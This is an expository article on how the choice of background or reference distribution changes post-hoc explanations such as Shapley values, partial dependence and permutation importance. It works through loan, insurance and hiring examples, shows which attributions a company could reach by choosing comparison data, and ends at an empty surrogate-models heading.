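# How the choice of input distribution changes post-hoc explanations of machine learning models

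## What post-hoc explanations are and which inputs they use

A post-hoc explanation describes how a machine learning model behaves, and is computed after training without changing the model. The model is a function f that takes the features of one case, such as a person's income and debts, and returns a number, such as a risk score. Most modern models are too large for anyone to read directly, so explanation methods run the model on a set of inputs and summarize the outputs as a few numbers or a curve. Choosing a different set of inputs can give a different explanation of the same model.

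Developers use post-hoc explanations to debug models, for instance to check whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Auditors use them to look for discrimination. People turned down by a bank or university may want one so they can contest the decision or do better next time. In *Post-Hoc Explanations Fail to Achieve their Purpose in Adversarial Contexts*, Bordt, Finck and colleagues (2022) divide these uses by whether the parties share a goal. A company that builds a skin-cancer detector and the doctors who use it both want the most helpful explanation available. A bank and a customer it has refused have opposed interests, and the bank usually produces the explanation. They conclude that post-hoc explanations are unsuitable for cases like the bank's, partly because the bank has so many choices to make in producing them.

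### The common methods, applied to one loan

Suppose a bank scores applicants on wages w and savings s, both in thousands of euros, with the formula f(w, s) = w × s / 20, and lends to anyone who scores 60 or more. A real credit model would have dozens of features and no readable formula, but this simple one makes the arithmetic easy to follow. An applicant with wages of 30 and savings of 20 scores 30, so the bank refuses her.

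A feature attribution gives each feature a number for its contribution to her score. These could be −30 for wages and −40 for savings, as calculated below. A gradient is the rate at which the score changes when one feature changes slightly. At her wages and savings, the score rises by 1 point per extra thousand in wages and 1.5 points per extra thousand in savings. A counterfactual explanation gives a change that would have reversed the decision. If her savings had been 40 and her wages the same, she would have scored 60 and the bank would have lent to her.

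These are all local explanations, because each concerns one applicant. Summary explanations, such as partial dependence curves, describe the model's behaviour over many inputs. To draw a partial dependence curve for wages, an analyst takes a group of applicants, sets all their wages to 10 without changing their savings, averages the scores, and repeats this at 20, 30 and so on. For the bank's formula, the curve is a straight line whose slope is the group's average savings divided by 20. The average score therefore rises by 2 points per thousand in wages if the group's average savings are 40, but by only half a point if they are 10.

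Permutation importance measures how much the model's accuracy drops when one feature carries no information. The analyst shuffles the wages column, so that each past applicant gets someone else's wages, and records how much worse the model then predicts who repaid. *Permutation feature importance*, a page in the user guide of the Python library scikit-learn, gives the example of a model that predicts the progression of diabetes. The model's R² (the share of variance it accounts for) is 0.356 on held-out patients. Over 30 shuffles of each feature, R² falls by an average of 0.204 for one blood measurement and 0.176 for body mass index.

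A surrogate model is a simple model, often linear, that an analyst fits to imitate the complex one on some set of inputs. Its coefficients are the explanation. A surrogate fitted to the whole applicant pool gives a summary explanation. The popular method LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations) fits a surrogate to artificial inputs near a single applicant, so its explanation is local.

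An explanation of one person's score can still depend on other people's data. Attributions almost always do, because a contribution of −30 is only meaningful relative to another score the applicant might have had.

### The Shapley value against a single baseline

The most common way to compute attributions is the Shapley value, a method from cooperative game theory that divides a payoff among players who earned it together. In the loan example, the players are the two features, and the payoff is the difference between the applicant's score and a comparison score. Since f can't run with a feature missing, the simplest remedy is to fill in that feature's value from a second input, the baseline. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, call this version Baseline Shapley.

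The baseline is an accepted applicant with wages of 50 and savings of 40, who scores 100. The refused applicant scores 70 points less. The features are switched from the baseline's values to hers, one at a time. The effect of each switch depends on which comes first, so a feature's Shapley value is its average effect over all possible orders.

| Order | Change due to wages | Change due to savings |
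|---|---|---|
| Wages first | 100 to 60: −40 | 60 to 30: −30 |
| Savings first | 50 to 30: −20 | 100 to 50: −50 |
| Average | −30 | −40 |

Writing w′ and s′ for the baseline's values, the attribution to wages is

φ(wages) = ½ [f(w, s′) − f(w′, s′)] + ½ [f(w, s) − f(w′, s)],

and the two attributions add up to the full −70. With more features the number of orders grows too fast to list, and software typically samples orders or uses a shortcut. Integrated gradients, a related method for models with well-defined gradients, moves in a straight line from the baseline to the applicant and accumulates the gradients on the way. For this formula it also gives −30 and −40, though on other functions the two methods can disagree.

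Advocates of the Shapley value cite a uniqueness theorem, which shows that it is the only rule under which a player who never contributes gets nothing, interchangeable players get equal shares, the shares add up to the payoff, and the shares for a sum of games are the sums of the shares for each game. But the theorem assumes fixed payoffs, and here they depend on the baseline. Suppose the baseline is instead another refused applicant, who has wages of 10, savings of 40 and a score of 20. The same steps now give wages +30 and savings −20. The applicant's wages now count in her favour rather than against her, although neither she nor the model has changed. Sundararajan and Najmi call the uniqueness result meaningless, given how many versions of the Shapley value are in use.

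There is also no obviously neutral baseline. A baseline of zero wages and zero savings would give each feature an attribution of +15, but *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) warns that the meaning of zero can be arbitrary and lead to counterintuitive attributions. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) argues more generally that tabular data rarely have a neutral reference, so the choice between zero, the mean and the median can change the whole attribution.

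In practice, most Shapley software compares the applicant with many baselines and averages the results. The baselines are called the background, and the inputs being explained are called the foreground. The result for a single pair, such as −30 and −40 above, is a pointwise explanation. Averaging can hide a feature's influence because positive and negative attributions cancel. A background made up of the two comparison applicants in equal parts gives savings −30 and wages exactly zero, although wages mattered a good deal in both comparisons. Merrick and Taly showed the same effect with real data in *The Explanation Game* (2019), where they explained a model's prediction of 210 bicycle rentals in a certain hour. The hour of the day had a mean attribution of only 3 rentals, yet it had the largest attribution of any feature in over 60% of the single comparisons.

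### Three distributions, and who picks the third

The training distribution is the source of the examples the bank used to build its model. The deployment distribution describes the applicants the model assesses once it is in use, and it drifts away from the training distribution as wages rise or the bank starts advertising to students. The explanation method evaluates the model on the reference distribution, which can match either of the others but does not have to. Woźnica, Pękala and colleagues (2021) note in *Do Not Explain Without Context* that the data behind an explanation need not be the model's training or test data, and that different questions call for different data sets.

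Sometimes an analyst chooses the comparison group deliberately. Woźnica and colleagues explain a model's valuation of a professional goalkeeper whose reflexes are rated 82. That rating raises his predicted value a great deal when he is compared with all footballers, raises it less when he is compared with other goalkeepers, and lowers it when he is compared with the best goalkeepers. All three attributions are correct, but a goalkeeper who wants to know what to improve learns little from a comparison with several thousand outfield players.

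Merrick and Taly also treat the reference distribution as part of the question, to be chosen by the person asking it. In one of their examples, a lending model rejects a high-income borrower with a predicted default risk of 0.28. Relative to all applicants, the attributions to income, credit score and debt-to-income ratio all round to 0.00. Relative to accepted applicants, they are 0.02, 0.02 and 0.03. The number of recently opened accounts has the largest attribution in both comparisons, at 0.10 and 0.11 respectively, so the choice of reference group changes the secondary findings but not the main one.

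Analysts often leave the choice of input distribution to the software. In SHAP, a widely used Python library for Shapley attributions, the general-purpose explainer requires the analyst to supply background data, which can be the whole training set, a clustered summary of it or a single reference row. The library's explainer for tree-based models can run without background data. According to the SHAP documentation, it then uses counts, stored in the model, of how many training examples went down each branch. If the analyst does supply data, one of SHAP's standard tools for filling in missing features keeps at most 100 rows by default. The default in the R package kernelshap is 200.

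Such defaults can matter. When Merrick and Taly explained their bicycle prediction with 100 randomly drawn references, the 95% confidence interval for the contribution of the hour of the day ran from −36 to 15 rentals, so it was unclear whether the hour raised or lowered the prediction. Using the full test set narrowed the interval to between 0.0 and 5.1. More data reduces this sampling noise but doesn't remove a difference between two reference groups.

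Finally, the audited company may choose the reference dataset. Bordt and colleagues list this dataset among the things that let a provider influence an explanation, along with the explanation algorithm, its parameters and the exact shape of the model's decision boundary. The company has this influence even if it means no harm, and later sections describe how it can use it deliberately.

*RelShap* (2026), which proposes a variant of the Shapley method, treats the choice between training data and the full dataset as a design detail with negligible effect, provided that the two distributions are aligned. That is plausible for two samples from the same population, but it does not show that the effect is negligible for a reference group of accepted applicants or top goalkeepers. The paper also acknowledges that heavily skewed background data can distort the result.

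### Explanations as statistics of functions

The methods above look like a miscellany, but one definition covers them. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, define a statistic of a function as a rule F that takes a model, a probability distribution and a point, and returns k numbers:

F : 𝓕(ℝᵈ) × 𝓟(ℝᵈ) × ℝᵈ → ℝᵏ

Here d is the number of features, 𝓕(ℝᵈ) is the set of all real-valued functions of those features, and 𝓟(ℝᵈ) is the set of all probability distributions over them. On this view, post-hoc explanations are statistics of functions, just as a mean is a statistic of a population. Reporting an explanation without its distribution is therefore like reporting a mean income without saying which population it describes.

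Some methods don't use all three arguments. A gradient doesn't depend on the distribution, and a partial dependence curve doesn't depend on the point. Permutation importance fits this form if the distribution covers the outcomes (who repaid) as well as the features. The explanation dimension, k, is 2 for the attributions in the loan example and 20 for a partial dependence curve evaluated at 20 wage levels.

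The definition is deliberately broad. It also covers a model's error rate and measures of its fairness, and it does not require F to be useful to anyone. Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg treat usefulness as a separate matter, which depends on whether the k numbers have a clear relation to a question that a person would ask. They think many attribution methods lack such a relation, because the methods all address which features are important but give very different answers. They advise auditors who care about fairness to compute a fairness measure directly rather than infer fairness from attributions. They disagree with the main rival view, that algorithmic explanations should resemble the reasons people give for their own decisions, because they consider the resemblance superficial.

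The definition treats the model, the applicant and the distribution as separate arguments, so one can hold the first two fixed, vary only the distribution, and measure how far the k numbers move. In the loan example, the attribution to wages moved from −30 to +30. The choice of allowed backgrounds limits this movement. If the background may contain only the two comparison applicants, in any proportion, the attribution to wages can take any value between −30 and +30, and the attribution to savings any value between −40 and −20. The two values are not independent, since a background that gives wages an attribution of zero must give savings −30.

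## How each method's output depends on its reference distribution

In the loan example, changing the background changed the attributions because the Shapley value compares one score with another. Other methods use the reference distribution at other steps, so a change that reverses one explanation can leave another unchanged. A small model makes the methods easy to compare. In *Explanation Design in Strategic Learning*, Vo, Chau and colleagues (2026) explain the function f(x) = x₁ − x₂² for a person with x₁ = 16 and x₂ = 4, whose score is 0. The score could be a risk that determines an insurance premium, so lower is better. The two features are independent, and under the reference distribution, D, x₂ is uniform either between 2 and 5 or between 2 and 8.

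### Where the distribution enters each formula

For a model with d features, the Shapley value of feature i is a weighted sum over all sets S of the other features. Game theorists call these sets coalitions.

φᵢ = Σ over S of [|S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

Here v(S) is the model's expected output when only the features in S are known. The weights are fixed, so D can enter only through v. Under marginal sampling, the default in SHAP's general-purpose explainer, the software draws complete rows X from D and overwrites the features in S with the person's own values x:

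v(S) = E[f(x on S, X elsewhere)]

Because this v averages over background rows, the attribution is the average of the pointwise attributions against each row. Against a row whose second feature is b, the person's x₂ contributes b² − 16, so its attribution is the mean of b² minus 16. If x₂ is uniform on [2, 5] in the background, the mean of b² is 13 and the attribution is −3. If x₂ is uniform on [2, 8], the mean is 28 and the attribution is +12. With the lower limit fixed at 2, the attribution changes from negative to positive when the upper limit passes about 5.7.

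The derivative of the score with respect to x₂ at this point is −8 whichever background the insurer picked, so a slightly higher x₂ would lower this person's score. Vo and colleagues conclude that the person can't tell from the Shapley value which way to change the feature. An attribution of +12 means only that the person's x₂ gives a higher score than the reference population's values would give on average.

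Conditional sampling uses a different v, which averages only over inputs that agree with the person on the known features:

v(S) = E[f(X) | X = x on S]

When features are independent, knowing some of them gives no information about the rest, so both versions give −3 and +12. The two versions differ when features are correlated.

For integrated gradients, the straight-line path from a baseline b to x gives the formula

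IGᵢ(x, b) = (xᵢ − bᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (b + t(x − b)) dt

The result depends on D if the analyst averages the integral over baselines drawn from D. In the example, the integral is again b² − 16, and the averages are again −3 and +12.

The height of the partial dependence curve for feature j at the value z is

PDⱼ(z) = E[f(X with Xⱼ set to z)]

For x₂ this is E[X₁] − z². The distribution of x₂ does not affect the result, because the analyst overwrites x₂. Only the distribution of the other features matters, and in a model without interactions it just shifts the whole curve up or down. In the loan example, the bank's formula multiplies wages by savings, which is why the group's average savings changed the slope of its curve.

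Accumulated local effects (ALE) were designed for correlated features. For each value v of feature j, the analyst averages the derivative over inputs that actually have that value, then adds up these averages from the lowest value z₀ to z:

ALEⱼ(z) = ∫ from z₀ to z of E[∂f/∂xⱼ (X) | Xⱼ = v] dv + constant

In the insurance example, the ALE curve is −z² plus a constant, the same shape as partial dependence. The two curves can differ for the bank's formula. Suppose savings average half of wages at every wage level, and the average wage is 40. Partial dependence gives a straight line that rises by 1 point per thousand in wages. The ALE curve rises by only a quarter of a point per thousand at wages of 10, where people have little saved, and by 2 points per thousand at wages of 80. Woźnica and colleagues warn against treating the two curves as equivalent, since an analyst can draw different conclusions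 from them. Both curves depend on the sample, and a later section describes how someone can flatten them by altering the data.

Permutation importance compares two distributions built from the same data. Woźnica and colleagues write it as a ratio of losses, where L measures the error of a prediction for an outcome Y:

importance of i = E[L(Y, f(X)) with feature i shuffled] / E[L(Y, f(X)) with the data intact]

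Scikit-learn subtracts the two performance scores instead of dividing the losses. In the example, suppose the true outcome is the model's prediction plus noise. Shuffling x₂ then raises the mean squared error by twice the variance of x₂², which is about 74 on [2, 5] and 614 on [2, 8]. If x₁ has a variance of 100, shuffling it raises the error by 200 in either case. So x₁ is the more important feature for the first population and x₂ for the second, although the model is the same for both. When importance is instead a ratio of losses, every feature looks less important if the model predicts badly on a new population, because the loss in the denominator is already high.

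For a surrogate model, the analyst chooses the simple function g that minimizes

Σ over z of π(z) × [f(z) − g(z)]²

where z runs over a set of inputs and π(z) is the weight given to each. A summary surrogate gives equal weight to a sample of the whole population. LIME generates artificial inputs by perturbing the features, and gives more weight to those near the person. The reference distribution thus enters twice, through the way the software draws the perturbations and through how quickly the weight falls with distance. A straight line fitted with equal weights in the example has a slope of −7 for x₂ on [2, 5] and −10 on [2, 8]. As the neighbourhood around x₂ = 4 shrinks, the slope approaches the derivative, −8.

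A surrogate fitted to a narrow neighbourhood can mislead people who rely on it further away. Vo and colleagues imagine a customer with a single feature, x = 5, whose predicted risk is x², or 25. The insurer gives her the tangent line at that point, 10x − 25. According to the line, moving from 5 to 2 would cut her predicted risk by 30, which would justify the 27 units of effort required. The model's prediction actually falls by only 21, leaving her 6 units worse off than if she had done nothing.

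The table collects the results for x₂ in the insurance example.

| Explanation of x₂ | x₂ uniform on [2, 5] | x₂ uniform on [2, 8] |
|---|---|---|
| Derivative at x₂ = 4 | −8 | −8 |
| Partial dependence, change from x₂ = 4 to 5 | −9 | −9 |
| ALE, change from x₂ = 4 to 5 | −9 | −9 |
| Slope of a linear surrogate with equal weights | −7 | −10 |
| Shapley value, marginal or conditional | −3 | +12 |
| Integrated gradients, averaged over baselines | −3 | +12 |
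| Rise in mean squared error when x₂ is shuffled | 74.4 | 614.4 |

Only the attributions change sign, because they compare the person with a reference level that changes with the distribution. The first four rows instead describe how the output responds to x₂. If the model had interactions, the partial dependence and ALE curves would depend more on the distribution than they do here.

### Different backgrounds as different questions

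An attribution can change sign even in a linear model. If feature i has coefficient wᵢ, its marginal Shapley value is wᵢ × (xᵢ − E[Xᵢ]), where E[Xᵢ] is the feature's background average. The coefficient is the same for everyone, but the attribution changes sign whenever that average moves from one side of the person's value to the other. Woźnica and colleagues therefore reject the idea that these disagreements come from the complexity of modern models.

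Their credit-scoring case shows the effect with real data. They trained a gradient-boosted model (a large ensemble of decision trees) on ten variables from Give Me Some Credit, a public dataset of borrowers. They explained its prediction for one customer, who had defaulted but had a predicted value close to the median. When she was compared with all customers, or with those who repaid, monthly income was the most important variable, and it counted against her. When she was compared with other defaulters, income mattered less, and her late payments and use of revolving credit mattered more. The attribution to revolving credit was negative in this comparison and positive in the other two. The first two comparisons gave similar results because most people in the data had repaid.

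Woźnica and colleagues warn that the comparison with all customers can mislead the bank, because it shows only why her prediction differs from the average. Since she defaulted, they recommend comparing her with other customers who did not repay. The attribution to the goalkeeper's reflexes, described earlier, also changed sign when the comparison group changed.

Merrick and Taly, who treat the background as part of the question, see no contradiction between such explanations, because each answers a different contrastive question. One question is why this customer got her score rather than the scores typical of all customers, and another is why she didn't get the scores typical of people who repaid. Albini, Long and colleagues (2022), in *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations*, apply this idea to people who want to reverse a rejection. They compare four backgrounds for the same rejected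 applicant. Three are the same for every applicant:

- the whole training set
- the training examples whose recorded outcome differs from the applicant's
- the training examples for which the model predicts a different outcome

The fourth background is a set of inputs that the model accepts and that are similar to the applicant's, so it changes from person to person. In the paper's two-feature illustration, one feature appears to protect the applicant against rejection when the background is the training set, but contributes most to the rejection when the background is similar accepted applicants.

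Albini and colleagues recommend the fourth background for this purpose. On three public datasets, using the 100 nearest neighbours as the similar inputs, it did better than the alternatives on a score they devised for how well an attribution guides someone towards a different decision. The comparison somewhat favours this background, since it was designed to improve what the score measures. They also found that choosing the right background was not enough, because two rejected applicants can have nearly the same attributions when one needs to raise a feature and the other needs to lower it. Their method therefore also reports a direction, by checking whether the background average is above or below the applicant's value. The −3 and +12 in the insurance example lack this information.

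The contrastive reading seems to be a sound defence of the mathematics, but it means that whoever publishes an explanation has a duty to state the comparison behind it. If a bank tells a customer that her income counted against her but not whom it compared her with, she can't tell what question the explanation answers. The contrastive reading also doesn't justify the different answers that two analysts can get when they ask the same question but draw different random samples from the same population.

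### Sampling noise and a changed background

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations of the same case vary. They trained several types of model on four tabular datasets. They then held each trained model fixed and explained every test case five times, each time with a new background sample of 100 training rows. They compared every pair of runs by the distance between the attributions and by the ranking of the features, since people usually read an explanation as a short list of top features. Separately, they retrained the model and held the explainer's settings fixed. Retraining generally caused more disagreement on the two small datasets, while rerunning the explainer caused more on the two large ones.

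The distance between the explanations in a pair almost never exceeded the threshold that Hwang and colleagues derived from randomly generated attributions, but the feature rankings were much less stable. For a neural network trained on Give Me Some Credit, the two runs in a pair ranked different features first 42.9% of the time. For 67.7% of the 9,000 test cases, the five runs did not all rank the same feature first. On the small German Credit and Diabetes datasets, pairs differed in their top feature only 4.4% and 5.9% of the time. The rate is probably higher on the larger dataset because several of its features have attributions of nearly the same size, so small fluctuations can reorder them.

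For one applicant in German Credit, the explanations varied widely across the five runs. The model gave him a 94% probability of being a bad risk. One run listed the loan amount, his existing credits and the loan's duration as the top three reasons, while another listed his savings, checking account and credit history. The rank of existing credits ranged from second to eleventh. His case was unusual; for the median applicant in that dataset, three features each appeared in the top three in at least four of the five runs.

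Some of this noise comes from sampling the coalitions in the Shapley formula, which SHAP does when there are many features. Hwang and colleagues caution that their design doesn't fully separate this source from the choice of background rows, but some of their results help. Give Me Some Credit has ten features, and all 1,024 coalitions fitted within the computing limit, so the changing background rows are the most likely source of disagreement there. German Credit has 16 features and more than 65,000 coalitions, so SHAP had to sample them. When every run used all 790 training rows as the background, the top three features for neural networks still differed in roughly 9% to 13% of comparisons. That disagreement must come from sampling the coalitions, since the background was the same each time.

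More background data reduces the first kind of noise. On Give Me Some Credit, increasing the background from 100 to 1,600 random rows reduced the share of pairs whose top three features differed from 49% to 19%. On Diabetes, using the full training set as the background eliminated the disagreement.

Condensing the training data with k-means clustering, a common way to save time, changes the background distribution itself. The clustering replaces the data with, say, 100 representative points, which need not match any actual row. Hwang and colleagues found that this gave very similar attributions from run to run, but that they differed consistently from those computed with the full training set. For a decision tree on the Give Me Some Credit dataset, 89% of the k-means explanations had a different top three features from the full-data explanation, compared with 6% for ordinary random samples.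 Hwang and colleagues describe the condensed data as defining a different target, so agreement between reruns is not evidence that an analyst has used the intended background.

These results limit the claim in *RelShap* that choosing between the training data and the full dataset matters little when the two are aligned. Large random samples from one population do converge, as the claim implies. But at 100 rows, SHAP's usual limit, two samples from the same training set can give different leading features, and using a summary of that training set as the background can change most of the top-three feature lists. An auditor who reruns an explanation and gets a different answer should therefore increase the sample size first. If the difference persists, the two backgrounds probably represent different populations.

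### The dispute over marginal and conditional sampling

Two analysts with the same background data can still use it differently. Suppose a model's features include an applicant's age and a life stage (young, middle or older) determined by age. To explain the prediction for a 35-year-old, marginal sampling may combine her age with the life stage of a 63-year-old and evaluate the model on someone who is 35 and "older". Off-data inputs are inputs like this one, which an explanation method generates but real data almost never contain. In *RelShap*'s experiments on datasets with dependencies between columns, standard Shapley software broke at least one dependency in 64% to 74% of the coalitions it evaluated, depending on how it sampled them.

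Frye and colleagues raised this objection in *Shapley Explainability on the Data Manifold* (2021). Training doesn't constrain the model's output for a 35-year-old in the "older" category, so that output could be almost anything. The attribution still gives it the same weight as the output for a realistic input. Conditional sampling largely avoids the problem by filling in life stages that occur at age 35.

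The argument for marginal sampling is that its explanations reflect which features the model uses. *Feature Relevance Quantification in Explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2020) treats a missing feature as an intervention on the model's input. Setting one input to a new value does not change the others, however strongly they were correlated in the data.

In an example adapted from *RelShap*, X₁ takes the values 1 to 8 with equal probability, X₂ is half of X₁ rounded up, and the model is f(x) = x₁, so it ignores X₂. For a person with X₁ = 8 and X₂ = 4, the score is 3.5 above average. Marginal sampling attributes all 3.5 to X₁. Conditional sampling attributes 2 to X₁ and 1.5 to X₂, because knowing that X₂ = 4 narrows X₁ to 7 or 8 and raises the expected score from 4.5 to 7.5.

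Whether that 1.5 is a mistake depends on whether one applies the Shapley axioms to the model's calculation or to the payoffs under conditional sampling. Woźnica and colleagues note that Janzing and colleagues, and Kumar and colleagues in *Problems with Shapley-Value-Based Explanations as Feature Importance Measures* (2020), compare the two kinds of sampling by which axioms each satisfies. One axiom gives nothing to a player who never contributes. The positive attribution to X₂ appears to break this axiom because X₂ never contributes to the model's calculation. Under conditional sampling, however, the payoffs measure information about the output, which X₂ does contribute, so the attribution doesn't violate the axiom in that game.

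An auditor looking for discrimination could reasonably want either marginal or conditional attributions. Suppose a lending model uses postcodes, which are correlated with ethnicity, but not ethnicity itself. If the auditor includes ethnicity as an extra, unused input, marginal sampling gives it zero attribution, which is correct if the question is which inputs the model uses. Conditional sampling can give it a substantial attribution, which is useful if the question is whether scores are correlated with ethnicity, though it would be a poor guide to which line of code to change. According to Woźnica and colleagues, *True to the Model or True to the Data?* (Chen, Janizek and colleagues, 2020) concludes that the choice depends on what the analyst wants to explain. That seems the most defensible position, because the two methods measure different things.

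*RelShap* reports an experiment in which the correct explanation is supposedly known. Its test function returns 1 for anyone over 50 and 0 for anyone else, plus an extra amount that depends on life stage and is added only when age and life stage contradict each other. No real person triggers the extra amount, so the paper takes the correct explanation to be that age matters more. With marginal sampling, 31.8% of coalitions contained a contradiction, and life stage ranked first more often as the extra amount grew. Conditional sampling reduced the share with contradictions to 4.8%. The paper's own method, which fills in only combinations consistent with the known dependencies, eliminated contradictions and always ranked age first.

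The experiment measures the size of the problem well, but it doesn't settle the dispute. The function uses life stage, and advocates of marginal sampling would say an explanation should show that. Calling age the correct answer assumes that only realistic inputs count, which they dispute.

Conditional sampling also has practical drawbacks. The analyst has to estimate how each set of missing features depends on the known ones, which is difficult with many features, and errors in the estimate carry over into the attributions. The analyst still has to choose a reference distribution, because the dependence between wages and savings among all applicants may not hold among accepted ones. Conditional sampling does not remove sampling noise either. When Hwang and colleagues repeated conditional estimates five times for 79 people in the Diabetes data, the leading feature changed for 10.1% of them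 with one neural network and 12.7% with another. With marginal sampling, it changed for 13.9% and 16.5%.

The choice of reference distribution also affects the people who read the explanations. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* compared eight versions of the Shapley value, including marginal and conditional sampling, in 3,735 case reviews by 37 participants, some of them professional fraud analysts. None of the versions reliably improved decision accuracy over showing no explanation. Conditional explanations still raised the odds of a higher confidence rating by 58%, while the 11% rise with marginal explanations was within the margin of error.

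## Which explanations a choice of distribution can produce

Whoever picks the reference distribution for a fixed model can usually choose among many explanations, but seldom among all conceivable ones. In the loan example, a background of two comparison applicants could only produce attributions on the straight line from (−30, −40) to (+30, −20), with wages written first. If the bank may also use an applicant with no wages and no savings, whose pointwise explanation is (+15, +15), the attributions can lie anywhere in the triangle between the three points. The bank can then report zero for savings and anything from about +3 to +21 for wages. It can't report a negative number for wages and a positive one for savings, because no point in the triangle has those signs.

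### Averages of pointwise explanations

The triangle arises because marginal sampling averages pointwise explanations. Merrick and Taly proved this for any reference distribution D over inputs r:

φ(x; D) = Σ over r of D(r) × φ(x; r)

Chen, Lundberg and Lee (2019), in *Explaining Models by Propagating Shapley Values of Local Components*, proved the same result while correcting DeepSHAP, a fast version of SHAP for neural networks. The original DeepSHAP used the average input as its only baseline, which is not the same as averaging the explanations from separate baselines. For example, a background might contain two people, one with no wages and savings of 40, the other with wages of 60 and no savings. The refused applicant's attributions are (+45, −15) against the first person and (−15, +45) against the second, which average to (+15, +15). The average of the two people has wages of 30 and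 savings of 20, the same as the applicant, so using that average as the baseline gives (0, 0).

No weighting of those two people could produce attributions of (0, 0). Both people score zero, so the attributions measured against either of them add up to her full score of 30, and so does any weighted average. Hwang and colleagues found that K-means clustering changes attributions consistently. Because its centres are new inputs, it can produce explanations that no weighting of the original rows can.

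The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages, with non-negative weights that add up to 1. A discrete reference distribution assigns such weights to the permitted inputs. So when an explanation is an average of pointwise explanations, its reachable set is exactly the convex hull of the pointwise explanations of the permitted inputs. Continuous distributions don't enlarge this set, because the mean of a random point drawn from the pointwise explanations, if it exists, also lies in the hull.

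The same reasoning applies to partial dependence curves and to integrated gradients averaged over baselines. For the bank's formula, each applicant contributes a straight line in wages whose slope is that applicant's savings divided by 20. The partial dependence curve is the average of these lines, so it can have any slope between the lowest and highest of theirs, but no choice of applicants can make it bend, or fall as wages rise.

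### A model with two yes-or-no features

Merrick and Taly use a model simple enough to work out every explanation that a choice of distribution can produce. A moving company hires only men who are good lifters. The model is f(x) = x₁ × x₂, where x₁ is 1 for a man and 0 otherwise, and x₂ is 1 for a good lifter and 0 otherwise. The applicant being explained is a man who lifts well, so x = (1, 1) and his score is 1. He can be compared with four possible applicants, one for each combination of x₁ and x₂.

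| Comparison applicant | Their score | Attribution to being male | Attribution to lifting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman, poor lifter (0, 0) | 0 | ½ | ½ |
| Woman, good lifter (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Man, poor lifter (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Man, good lifter (1, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The hull of these four pairs is the triangle with corners (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1), which contains every pair of non-negative numbers that add up to 1 or less. The company can produce any pair (a, b) in this triangle by giving probability a to women who lift well, b to men who lift poorly, and the rest to men who lift well. It can therefore produce any division of the credit, but not a negative attribution, because changing a comparison applicant's feature to his value never lowers the score.

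Explanations from published methods already fall at different points in this triangle. In Merrick and Taly's applicant pool, 10% are women who lift poorly, 40% are men who lift poorly and 50% are men who lift well. Marginal sampling from this pool gives 0.05 to being male and 0.45 to lifting well, although the model treats the two features identically. Merrick and Taly trace the difference to the pool, where far more applicants are male than lift well. A uniform distribution over the four kinds of applicant gives 0.375 to each feature.

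A company that wanted to hide its preference for men could compare a man only with other men, which makes the attribution to being male zero. Comparing someone with similar people can also be sensible. Chen and colleagues explain a model's mortality prediction for a 67-year-old man. His age and sex account for most of his high predicted risk when he is compared with the general population, but neither matters much when he is compared with men over 60, and he may have no cause for concern. Chen and colleagues present being able to choose the background distribution as a benefit, since a doctor would rarely compare him with people in their thirties.

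Conditional sampling does not fit the averaging formula, as Merrick and Taly point out, so the hull result does not apply to it. Mixing two backgrounds does not simply mix their conditional explanations. For example, suppose a second model hires men and ignores lifting. At one depot 90% of applicants are men and 90% lift well, and at another both figures are 10%. The two features are independent within each depot, so lifting gets a conditional attribution of zero against either depot's applicants. If the company pools the depots in equal parts, lifting gets 0.16, because in the pooled data a good lifter is probably from the first depot and so probably a man.

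### How few inputs are enough

A company can reach a given explanation with a small background. Constantin Carathéodory proved in 1911 that any point in the convex hull of a compact set in k dimensions is a weighted average of at most k + 1 of the set's points, and Ernst Steinitz later extended the theorem to all sets. For an attribution with ten features, eleven weighted inputs are therefore enough to reproduce any attribution that a background of a million rows would give.

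The proof removes inputs one at a time. When more than k + 1 inputs have positive weight, the analyst can always move weight between them without changing the average or the total. The analyst keeps moving weight in the same way until one input has none left, drops that input, and repeats until at most k + 1 remain.

In the hiring example, the uniform background gives each of the four kinds of applicant a weight of ¼, and the resulting explanation is (0.375, 0.375). The pair for women who lift poorly, (½, ½), is halfway between (1, 0) and (0, 1), the pairs for women who lift well and men who lift poorly. The company can therefore drop the women who lift poorly and split their weight equally between those two groups without changing the explanation. Each of the two groups then has weight ⅜, and the men who lift well keep their weight of ¼.

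Software that accepts only a list of rows weights them equally, but repeating rows can approximate any other weights. SHAP's k-means option already weights each centre by the size of its cluster. Carathéodory's theorem limits how many inputs the background needs, but not how unusual the background can be. The next section covers how far a background must depart from the real population to reach a given target.

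### When the hull is the whole space

An average of pointwise explanations can be manipulated to take any value only if the convex hull of those explanations is the whole k-dimensional space, although researchers sometimes describe manipulated explanations as arbitrary.

In a linear model, the attribution to feature i against a single baseline r is wᵢ × (xᵢ − rᵢ). If every weight is non-zero and the baseline can take any real values, a single baseline can produce any list of attributions. If each feature of the baseline must stay within a range, each attribution is also limited to a range, and the possible lists form a box. If the baselines must be real rows of data, weighted averages over them can produce any point in the convex hull of the rows' individual attributions. This hull is smaller than the box when no row combines the extreme values.

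The loan formula shows what happens when the output has a limit in one direction. If the bank may invent any baselines with non-negative wages and savings, it can produce any pair of attributions whose sum is at most 30. The sum can't be higher because it equals the applicant's score of 30 minus the background's average score, and no baseline scores below zero. Baselines with no wages or no savings can produce every pair that adds up to exactly 30, and mixing in very rich baselines lowers the sum without limit. The bank could report −1,000,000 for wages and +1,000,000 for savings, but only by using baselines with absurdly high incomes. If the baselines' wages and savings can't exceed 100, the attribution to wages must lie between −210 and +90.

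Most classifiers output a probability, so their attributions cannot be arbitrary. Switching a feature can change a probability by at most 1, so every Shapley value lies between −1 and 1. The sum of the attributions is also limited. For example, a model gave the German Credit applicant a 94% probability of being a bad risk, so no background can make that applicant's attributions add up to less than −0.06.

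Under marginal sampling, a feature that the model ignores gets zero attribution whatever the background. A feature that the model uses can also get zero, either because its effects cancel out, as they did for wages in the loan example, or because everyone in the background has the same value for it as the person whose prediction is being explained.

### Surrogate models

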